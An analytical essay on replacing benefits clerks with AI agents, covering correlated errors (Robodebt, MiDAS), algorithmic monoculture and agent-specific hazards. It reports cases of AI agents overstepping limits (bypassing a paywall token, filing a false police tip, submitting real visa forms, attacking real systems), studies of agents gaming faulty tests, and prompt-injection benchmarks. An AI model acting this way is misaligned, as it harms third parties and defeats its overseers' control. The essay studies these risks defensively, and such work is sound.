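Let n be the number of decisions, p the chance that any one of them is wrong, and r the correlation between errors on any two of them. If r is 0, the errors are independent. If r is 1, the decisions are all right or all wrong together. The expected number of errors is np whatever r is, but the variance, which measures how far the total tends to stray from that number, depends heavily on r:

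variance = n p (1 − p) (1 + (n − 1) r)

The first part, n p (1 − p), is the variance if errors are independent. The bracket grows with n because each decision can be wrong together with any of the n − 1 others. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

For 10,000 decisions at a 1% error rate, we expect 100 errors in every row of this table.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the total |
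|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 315 |

With independent errors, the total will nearly always be between 80 and 120. A standard deviation of 315 around an average of 100 means that the total is usually low and occasionally very high. For example, suppose there is one chance in eleven that a fault affects 10.9% of claims, and the system makes no other mistakes. Ten times out of eleven the council has no errors, and the other time it has about 1,090. The average is still 100, and r is 0.1.

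The difference grows with the number of decisions. In a million decisions we expect 10,000 errors, with a standard deviation of about 100 if the errors are independent and about 31,500 if r is 0.1.

Clerks' errors aren't fully independent either, since a clerk who misunderstands a rule will keep misapplying it. But if 1,000 clerks handle ten claims each, one clerk's misunderstanding can affect at most ten claims. If the correlation of 0.1 holds only between claims handled by the same clerk, the standard deviation rises from 10 to only 14.

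A good test before launch would catch a fault that already affects 11% of claims, but not one that appears later, such as a broken data feed.

### Appeals and the people affected

If one person in twenty appeals against a wrong decision and clerks make 100 unrelated mistakes, the council gets about five appeals, corrects those and never hears about the other 95. When the system makes the same mistake 1,090 times, about 55 people appeal. If the council treats each appeal as a separate case, it corrects 55 awards and leaves 1,035 people with the wrong amount. To correct those too, it has to notice that the 55 appeals have the same cause, search its records for everyone else affected and recalculate their awards.

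The burden on each person differs too. If the council recalculates 1,000 claimants' awards every month for a year, it makes 12,000 decisions and, at a 1% error rate, about 120 errors. If the errors are independent, about 114 people get the wrong amount, nearly all of them for a single month. If a fixed fault causes the errors, ten people get the wrong amount in all twelve months. Most people can get through one month of underpayment, but a tenant who is underpaid for a year may be evicted.

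### Robodebt

Before Australia introduced Robodebt in 2015, its welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the earnings people declared with what their employers had told the tax office. This found about 300,000 mismatches a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle it, made the employer supply detailed pay records.

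Under Robodebt the agency stopped asking employers. It sent the person a letter, and if they didn't supply evidence of their earnings, sometimes from five years before, the program divided the total the employer had reported evenly across the fortnights of the employment period. A student might earn A$15,000 in ten fortnights and honestly claim benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year. If the employer had reported the whole year as the employment period, the program would count A$577 of earnings in every fortnight, including the 16 in which the student earned nothing. The agency could then demand repayment of benefits the student was entitled to.

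Glenn examined the scheme's accuracy in 2017. The agency ended up raising no debt in about 20% of cases, which was consistent with the old manual process, and he was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the agency had. This amounted to a finding of equivalence, and it was badly misleading for two reasons.

A case could end with no debt only if somebody corrected the figures, and a wrong debt that nobody disputed counted as a success. According to the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of those in the online scheme, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaged income.

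The other reason is volume. The agency planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. Even if the 20% rate had been a fair measure, the number of people facing a false alarm would have risen from about 4,000 a year to about 157,000. By the autumn of 2016 the program was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the officers' yearly caseload. A fault that took a month to notice would therefore reach about 80,000 people instead of about 1,500.

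The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the government continued it until November 2019. Judging by review counts in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), about four in five of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came after the beginning of 2017.

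Individual appeals didn't stop Robodebt. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling settled only one person's case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency set up a system to flag tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues to senior officials. It also recommended a body to audit automated decisions.

The remedy that worked covered all the affected cases at once. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge declared that a debt was invalid if it rested only on averaged tax data, without other evidence that the person had earned a steady income. This single declaration meant that nobody had to argue the point separately in 433,000 cases. The government paid about A$112 million under the 2021 settlement and agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million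 more under the settlement that the court approved in June 2026. The last payments should arrive by July 2028.

The fault was more in the rule than in the software. From July 2015, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 mismatches before the online system took over. People who follow the same bad instruction also make correlated errors, though software made it practical to follow this one a million times.

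### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system that flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. In many of them, the system made the fraud finding and set the penalty on its own. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these computer-only findings, and 93% were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first 14,454. The agency overturned 6,872 (47.5%), and in 72% of those it had originally averaged the claimant's quarterly wages. The staff-assisted cases may have been stronger, so the gap between 93% and 47.5% doesn't reliably measure what staff contributed. But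 staff who work from the same averaged wages as the computer tend to repeat its mistakes.

MiDAS apparently also had a fault in how it imported data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. When the state finished its review in August 2017, it had cleared about 44,000 people, according to WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017). The agency was by then refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

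Robodebt and MiDAS did this without modern AI. They aren't pure examples of equal accuracy, since careful officers would have got far fewer cases wrong. But a system as accurate as officers on average could still fail in the same way whenever an assumption it applied across cases stopped being true.

### One model, many organisations

A person whom one lender wrongly refuses can usually try another. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model, weakens that protection. If three lenders each wrongly refuse a good applicant 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will refuse her one time in 1,000, compared with one time in ten if they all use the same model.

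In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a model of hiring to show that monoculture can also make the organisations themselves worse off. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each ranks the candidates using either its own staff or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same list. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some such algorithm that both firms will choose to use, even though they would hire better people on average if both used their staff.

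In a small example, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. (This is the Mallows model, one of those the paper uses.) Staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

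| The firm uses | Other firm uses staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But once both have switched, each gets 6.18 instead of the 6.21 it started with. The firm that chooses second is worse off because it must take the next name on a list the other firm has already used. A fresh ranking would have given it a second opinion on the people who were left.

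The loss here is only about 0.5%, and a much better algorithm would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Applicants whom no firm will interview are probably a greater worry than the average quality of hires.

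Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used real résumés and job descriptions to simulate a market where every firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them were surely poor matches, so not all of the 20% is unfair. If every firm used the same model to fill the same job, 75% would get none, because all the firms would interview the same quarter.

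The same study found that a single shared model also had a benefit. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who got jobs under the shared model were more likely to get one they preferred, because the few it favoured could choose among several offers. Applying widely also mattered less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. That helps people without the time to apply everywhere, but leaves people the model ranks low with less recourse.

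### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models helps only if they fail on different cases, and there is only weak evidence that they do. Kim and colleagues compared how more than 350 language models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

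Newer studies mostly agree that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasts. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

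At least one paper, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), found a contrary result. The errors of Claude and Gemini, the two most faithful models on its 62 tasks, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the weaker models' errors correlated at about 0.90. Some of the high correlations may also be overstated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested numerical estimates by small models and found an average correlation of 0.83 between their errors, which fell to about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme cases. It notes that mistakes in the answer key could cause some of this correlation, since every model that answered correctly would appear to make the same error.

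This matters to a council that plans to have a second model check the agent's decisions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

chance both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and r is the correlation between the two models' errors on the same claim. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss the same false claim 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, both miss it about 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times as often.

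Gorbett and colleagues found that using a second model from another company did little to reduce the false claims that both models accept. They read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. A more accurate second model would probably help more than a merely different one. Models that work together can also acquire bad behaviours from each other, which the next section covers.

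### Are shared errors easier to fix?

Defenders of a single system can reply that a shared error is easier to find and fix. A council with 1,000 clerks would have to retrain all of them to correct a shared misunderstanding, and it would have no list of the claims they got wrong. With one program, engineers can correct the fault once and rerun every old claim, and the council can then pay everyone what they are owed. People also share errors, as the staff who averaged incomes by hand did, so the system should be compared with actual clerks rather than with clerks whose errors are completely independent.

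This is a good argument about what is possible, but the repair depends on someone wanting to make it. Michigan found and cleared about 44,000 people, and it is hard to imagine a state doing that for mistakes scattered across thousands of caseworkers. Yet MiDAS ran for nearly two years before the agency stopped computer-only findings, and the full review took two more years. The Australian government continued averaging even though it had the records, the tribunal rulings and legal advice that the practice was unlawful.

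To help decide between the two views, the council could take 2,000 old claims with known correct answers, give each one to several clerks and to the agent, and compare which claims each gets wrong as well as how many. If the clerks' errors cluster on the same kinds of claim as much as the agent's do, replacing the clerks adds less risk than the formula suggests.

An agency could also audit a sample of clerks' past decisions and count how many of the errors were ever corrected. If one in twenty was, claimants may well be better off with a system whose faults take two years to find but are then fixed for everyone. If managers catch most of the clerks' mistakes within weeks, the clerks have the advantage in speed of correction.

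Detecting the effects of monoculture takes data that no single employer or lender has. New York City requires audits of hiring tools, but an audit of one company's tool can't reveal that 20 companies rejected the same person. A regulator could follow a group of applicants across firms and ask some lenders to approve a random few of the people whom every lender had refused. If those borrowers repaid about as often as borrowers with offers from several lenders, the shared model would have been shutting out good customers.

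## Risks that AI agents add to the job

An AI agent can fail in ways that never came up with a clerk or a rule-based program, and a test based on the old job may have no category for them. For example, a council that measures how many claims its agent gets wrong, and how those errors cluster, is counting only the kinds of mistake a clerk can make.

Some of these failures were impossible before, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a document. Others were possible but rare, because a clerk fears dismissal or a lawsuit, or has a conscience. An agent also works faster, uses more tools and runs in many copies, so any failure can affect more people.

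### Instructions hidden in a document

Suppose a claimant sends the council a bank statement containing a sentence that tells the council's software to record no savings and approve the claim. A clerk who noticed the sentence would report it. The rule-based program would not read it, because it takes figures only from the boxes on the form. The agent reads the whole file, and its language model receives both the council's instructions and the claimant's document as text, so it may treat words in the document as an order. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

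*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to measure the problem. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

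Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker can try more than once, and ten independent attempts at 8.5% would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. However, the contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know that much, so these rates don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

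*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed attack text and then with an attacker that adapted over up to 64 attempts per task. The table shows four of the seven agents.

| Model | Fixed attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded when it had to change something in the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
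| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

GPT-5.5 was about twice as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 to attackers who adapted, but a council that tested only with fixed attacks would conclude that it was about four times as safe. The last column matters most for a benefits office, because an attacker there wants to change an award. Even the best of these agents failed on about 8% of such tasks.

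Newer models seem much better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's tests no attack on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous model. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.3%, and attackers look for untested scenarios.

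How the attack arrives also matters. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly through chat, but tests found higher failure rates when attacks came through tools and outside content, a category that would include a claimant's bank statement.

### Getting past a restriction

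Where a rule-based program would stop with an error, an agent may look for a way around the obstacle. This is useful when the obstacle is a broken link but a problem when someone put it there on purpose.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got past a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

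According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators.

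An employer hiring an office temp wouldn't think to forbid inventing a witness statement about a murder, and could safely leave that rule out. A test based on the temp's job would leave it out too.

In another case, Claude was retrieving vote counts from the US state of Georgia, which normally charges for them. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that the model requested a token that let it query the state's dashboard without paying. The data were public totals, and Claude didn't access any voter registration records. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's live website in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load.

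Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, which seems right for the ones it describes. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed or the share of runs affected. A council can therefore use the report to decide which failures to look for, but not to estimate how often they will happen.

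Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious case. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, and the task was to break in. The rate therefore can't be applied to a benefits office, where nobody asks the agent to attack anything.

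### What used to hold a clerk back

A clerk with a backlog could clear it by marking missing payslips as received. Most don't, partly because they think it is wrong and partly because they could lose their jobs. An agent has no job to lose, so its restraint has to come from its training and instructions, or from controls around it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how well agents maintain that restraint when they are in contact with other agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating. The study's 17 experiments gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

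Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each labelled accepted or rejected. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid set up one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
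|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Team record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Agent saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had read, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Network, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

A buyer who tested these agents one at a time would have seen the 7% but not the 94%. In a benefits office, agents might read in each other's case notes that a claim closed without a payslip was accepted. People copy colleagues too, but someone who sees a colleague's shortcut rejected usually learns not to try it. About a third of these agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and they may learn a method from any cheat they see. The result for rejected cheats supports the second explanation,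 since those cheats still showed agents how to pass.

The network figures probably overstate the effect of a cheating neighbour. In some networks the honest agents posted warnings, which cut cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%, so agents without cheating neighbours were also more likely to be in networks with warnings. The comparison of 94% with 4% does not explain the first cheat in a team. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this mostly to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

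The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the 256-agent networks moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Nobody knows, therefore, how often this happens in offices.

Agents sometimes do what a conscientious employee would. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical statements. One found a flaw in the automatic checker, and other agents read the fraudulent proofs because the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents had solved 37 problems genuinely before the exploit helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27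 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fakes, warning others and filing complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports a test in which Claude kept raising a safety problem after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. Researchers constructed the scenario, so it is weak evidence about real offices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which exploits spread among OpenAI agents through a message board, and it found no evidence that any agent reported the misbehaviour or tried to stop it. Those agents may have been unrepresentative, since they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

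Whether an agent refuses depends on the model and on what other agents around it have done, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that agents lack conscience. An accuracy score doesn't measure either effect.

### Speed, tools and many copies

A dishonest clerk can falsify only as many claims as one person can handle, and a colleague may soon notice. An agent with access to wage records, email and payments can carry out every step of the fraud itself, on thousands of claims overnight.

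Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. In one case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it stopped on its own. A person making the same mistake by hand would have reached far fewer.

When Anthropic edited the record of another incident to include stronger signs that the systems under attack were real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking them, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic says the models never tried to hide what they had done, and it thinks such attacks are unlikely when nobody has asked for one.

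Rare failures also become regular when an agent handles a large volume of work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety findings for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (individual outputs). If an agent did so in 1 claim in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 claims would have about a 26% chance of including even one case, while a national agency with ten million claims a year would have about 1,000 cases. The rate per claim could be higher than the rate per completion, because an agent may produce dozens of completions for one claim.

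### Does comparison miss these risks?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Equivalence tests count the failures that mattered in the old job.
2. Agents can fail in ways that the old worker or program did not.
3. These new failures don't lower an agent's score on the old measure.
4. They are common or serious enough to change the decision about whether to use the agent.

If all four hold, an agent can pass the test and still be a worse choice than whatever it replaces.

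Most tests count only the failures that the replaced people or software could also make. Word error rate doesn't measure whether a captioning system obeys the caller's instructions, and Utah's agreement targets count prescriptions that a physician would have written differently. But the insurance claims for Waymo's cars include any crash that somebody claimed for, whether or not a human driver could have caused it. An agency that counts actual harm doesn't have to foresee how the harm will happen. This works only if the harm is discovered, and a claimant whose hidden instruction worked has no reason to report it. Attackers may also ignore a pilot with 200 claims and target the system once it handles 200,000.

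How new these failures are depends on what the agent is compared with. Almost everything in this section except the speed is new compared with a rule-based program. Clerks, however, also fall for forged letters, and a resourceful one might find a way around a fee. But text that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool the others, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next. Dziemian and colleagues even found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families.

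A test that uses only ordinary claims won't reveal the new failures, because ordinary claims contain no hostile text. Testers can fix this flaw in test design. A council could add 200 bank statements doctored with hostile text to its trial, give the same statements to clerks, and compare how often the agents and the clerks pay out.

How common the new failures must be to matter depends on the money at stake and the agent's permissions. For example, a council that spends £35 million a year on Housing Benefit might use an agent that cuts overpayments caused by official mistakes from 0.5% to 0.4% of spending, saving £35,000. If 200 claimants each try to gain £6,000 a year by hiding an instruction to the agent, and 2% succeed, the council loses £24,000 and is still better off with the agent. If 30% succeed, it loses £360,000. The ordinary accuracy test gives the same result in both cases, so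 it can't show whether the council is better off. A comparison that also measured how often hidden instructions succeed could.

### Wide functions, human hazards and marginal risk

A defender of comparison can correctly say that the council defined the function too narrowly. If the function is to pay the right people without letting anyone tamper with the decision or leak a file, a test of it would include hidden instructions. But people can only include hazards they have thought of. The instructions given to Claude Haiku 4.5 ruled out several kinds of harm, though not the false murder tip.

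People also bring risks that agents remove. Clerks get tired late in the afternoon, and a few take bribes, look up their neighbours' files or refuse claims from people they dislike. An agent has no use for a bribe, and a fair comparison should count this as well as the risk of hidden instructions. But the benefit is smaller than it looks, because a fraudster can get the same result with a hidden instruction, without paying anyone. This may also be safer for the fraudster, since a clerk who refuses a bribe knows who offered it and may call the police.

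Marginal risk, the usual way to combine these considerations, is the risk with the agent minus the risk without it. In the example with the £6,000 claims, some of the 200 dishonest claimants would have fooled a clerk with an ordinary lie. If 10 of the 60 who fooled the agent would also have fooled a clerk, the agent is responsible for the other 50 false claims, or £300,000.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a council choosing between an agent and a clerk, if it includes the hazards that only one of them has. People sometimes use the term to mean that an agent is acceptable because clerks make mistakes too, which leaves out those hazards. Adding up each council's marginal risk separately also misses correlated errors. If 300 councils rent the same model, hidden text that works against one may work against all of them in the same week. Each council might reasonably accept its own share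 of that risk, but central government, which refunds most of the money, should not accept the total.

### Liability without intention

Many legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended. Someone who sends the police a false tip usually commits an offence only if they know it is false. It is hard to say what Claude Haiku 4.5 knew, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip until September, so there may be nobody to hold responsible under such a rule.

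In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts needn't look for intentions in software. They say courts can instead hold AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and place the duty on the people and companies that design, deploy and use them. The law already applies such standards to people in many settings. For example, a careless driver is liable for a crash they didn't intend.

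In the Philadelphia case, a court following this approach would ask what a careful company does before it lets a model perform invented tasks on live websites. Blocking form submissions would have been easy, and Anthropic had already considered logins and purchases. The court wouldn't need a theory of the model's mind, and the approach fits UNCITRAL's rule attributing an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system.

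This is a good answer to the worry that agents leave nobody liable, but only a partial answer to the loss of restraint. A company that fears damages will invest in controls, but a clerk who fears dismissal may hesitate over a particular file, and a lawsuit two years later doesn't replace that hesitation. Negligence also requires a shared idea of reasonable care, and there is little agreement yet on what that means for agents. Courts may soon begin to define it. According to ABC News, OpenAI faces a lawsuit over an incident in which its agents allegedly entered the systems of AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

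### Adding agent hazards to the test

A council could borrow the FDA's "different questions" criterion, under which a device can't rely on an earlier one if its technology raises a significant new safety question. The council would apply this criterion before looking at any accuracy figures. If an agent raised a new question, the council wouldn't have to reject it, but the supplier would have to answer the question with separate evidence.

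| Question | Clerk | Rule-based program | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can text in a claimant's document change what the decision-maker does? | Sometimes, through a convincing lie | No | Yes, including through hidden instructions |
| Can it find a way around a restriction? | With effort, and at some personal risk | No | Yes |
| Does it change its behaviour after reading colleagues' work? | Somewhat | No | Some models do, sharply |
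| Can it mishandle thousands of claims in a day? | No | Yes | Yes |

As with medical devices, much depends on how the questions are worded. A supplier would rather ask "Can anyone deceive the decision-maker?", which applies to clerks too and so raises no new concern. The council should therefore write the questions itself before it invites bids.

A published list of agent hazards would save each council from starting from scratch. Anthropic has collected cases from simulated workplaces in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was standing in for someone else. Each case could become a test item. Any list will have gaps, so the council should also pay outsiders to look for failures that aren't on it.

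Staged release helps catch frequent failures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that AI companies already release some models to selected partners first. Utah's pilots start with approval of every prescription and later check only a sample. But after 250 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1.2%, and those cases don't show how the system would handle attackers who haven't appeared yet. The first stage should include testers who attack the system and can adapt when an attempt fails.

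Limits on what an agent can do are probably the most valuable of these remedies, because they work even against failures that nobody foresaw. The limits have to be technical. Anthropic's written instructions didn't stop the false tip, but a browser that couldn't send forms would have. The council could let the agent read documents and fill in fixed boxes such as "weekly rent", have the old program calculate the award, and require an officer to approve any change of bank details. A hidden instruction could still make the agent enter a false figure, but it couldn't make the agent send money to a stranger. However, an agent that can't email claimants or follow up an odd answer does less of the wide range of work that made it attractive.

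Automatic monitoring can supplement such limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the October report. Testing the tooling on those cases is necessary, but the result is weak evidence for the same reason that a program's perfect score on cases its engineers have just fixed is weak evidence.

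Finally, somebody has to be responsible for noticing an agent's mistakes. Anthropic discovered the false police tip on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. A named officer in the council should have the logs, the authority to switch the agent off and a deadline for telling the people affected. Without those powers, the officer would be blamed for mistakes they had no means to find or stop.

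### What regulators and standards bodies proposed in 2026

Official proposals for agents are still less developed than the rules for medical devices or credit. In January, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to make people meaningfully accountable for what it does. The US standards agency, NIST, asked the public in January how to secure AI agents and started an initiative in February to develop standards for them. American bank supervisors left agents out of their new guidance on models.

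In September, AI company leaders signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves, which President Trump described as "morally binding", according to ABC News. Cross reports that after the October disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created that month, demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents and cooperate with law enforcement, calling this "not optional".

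Immediate disclosure would have saved the Philadelphia police only about nine days, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. Disclosure would be more useful to a council choosing an agent if companies also had to report how many runs they had checked, because ten incidents in a thousand runs call for very different precautions than ten in a hundred million.
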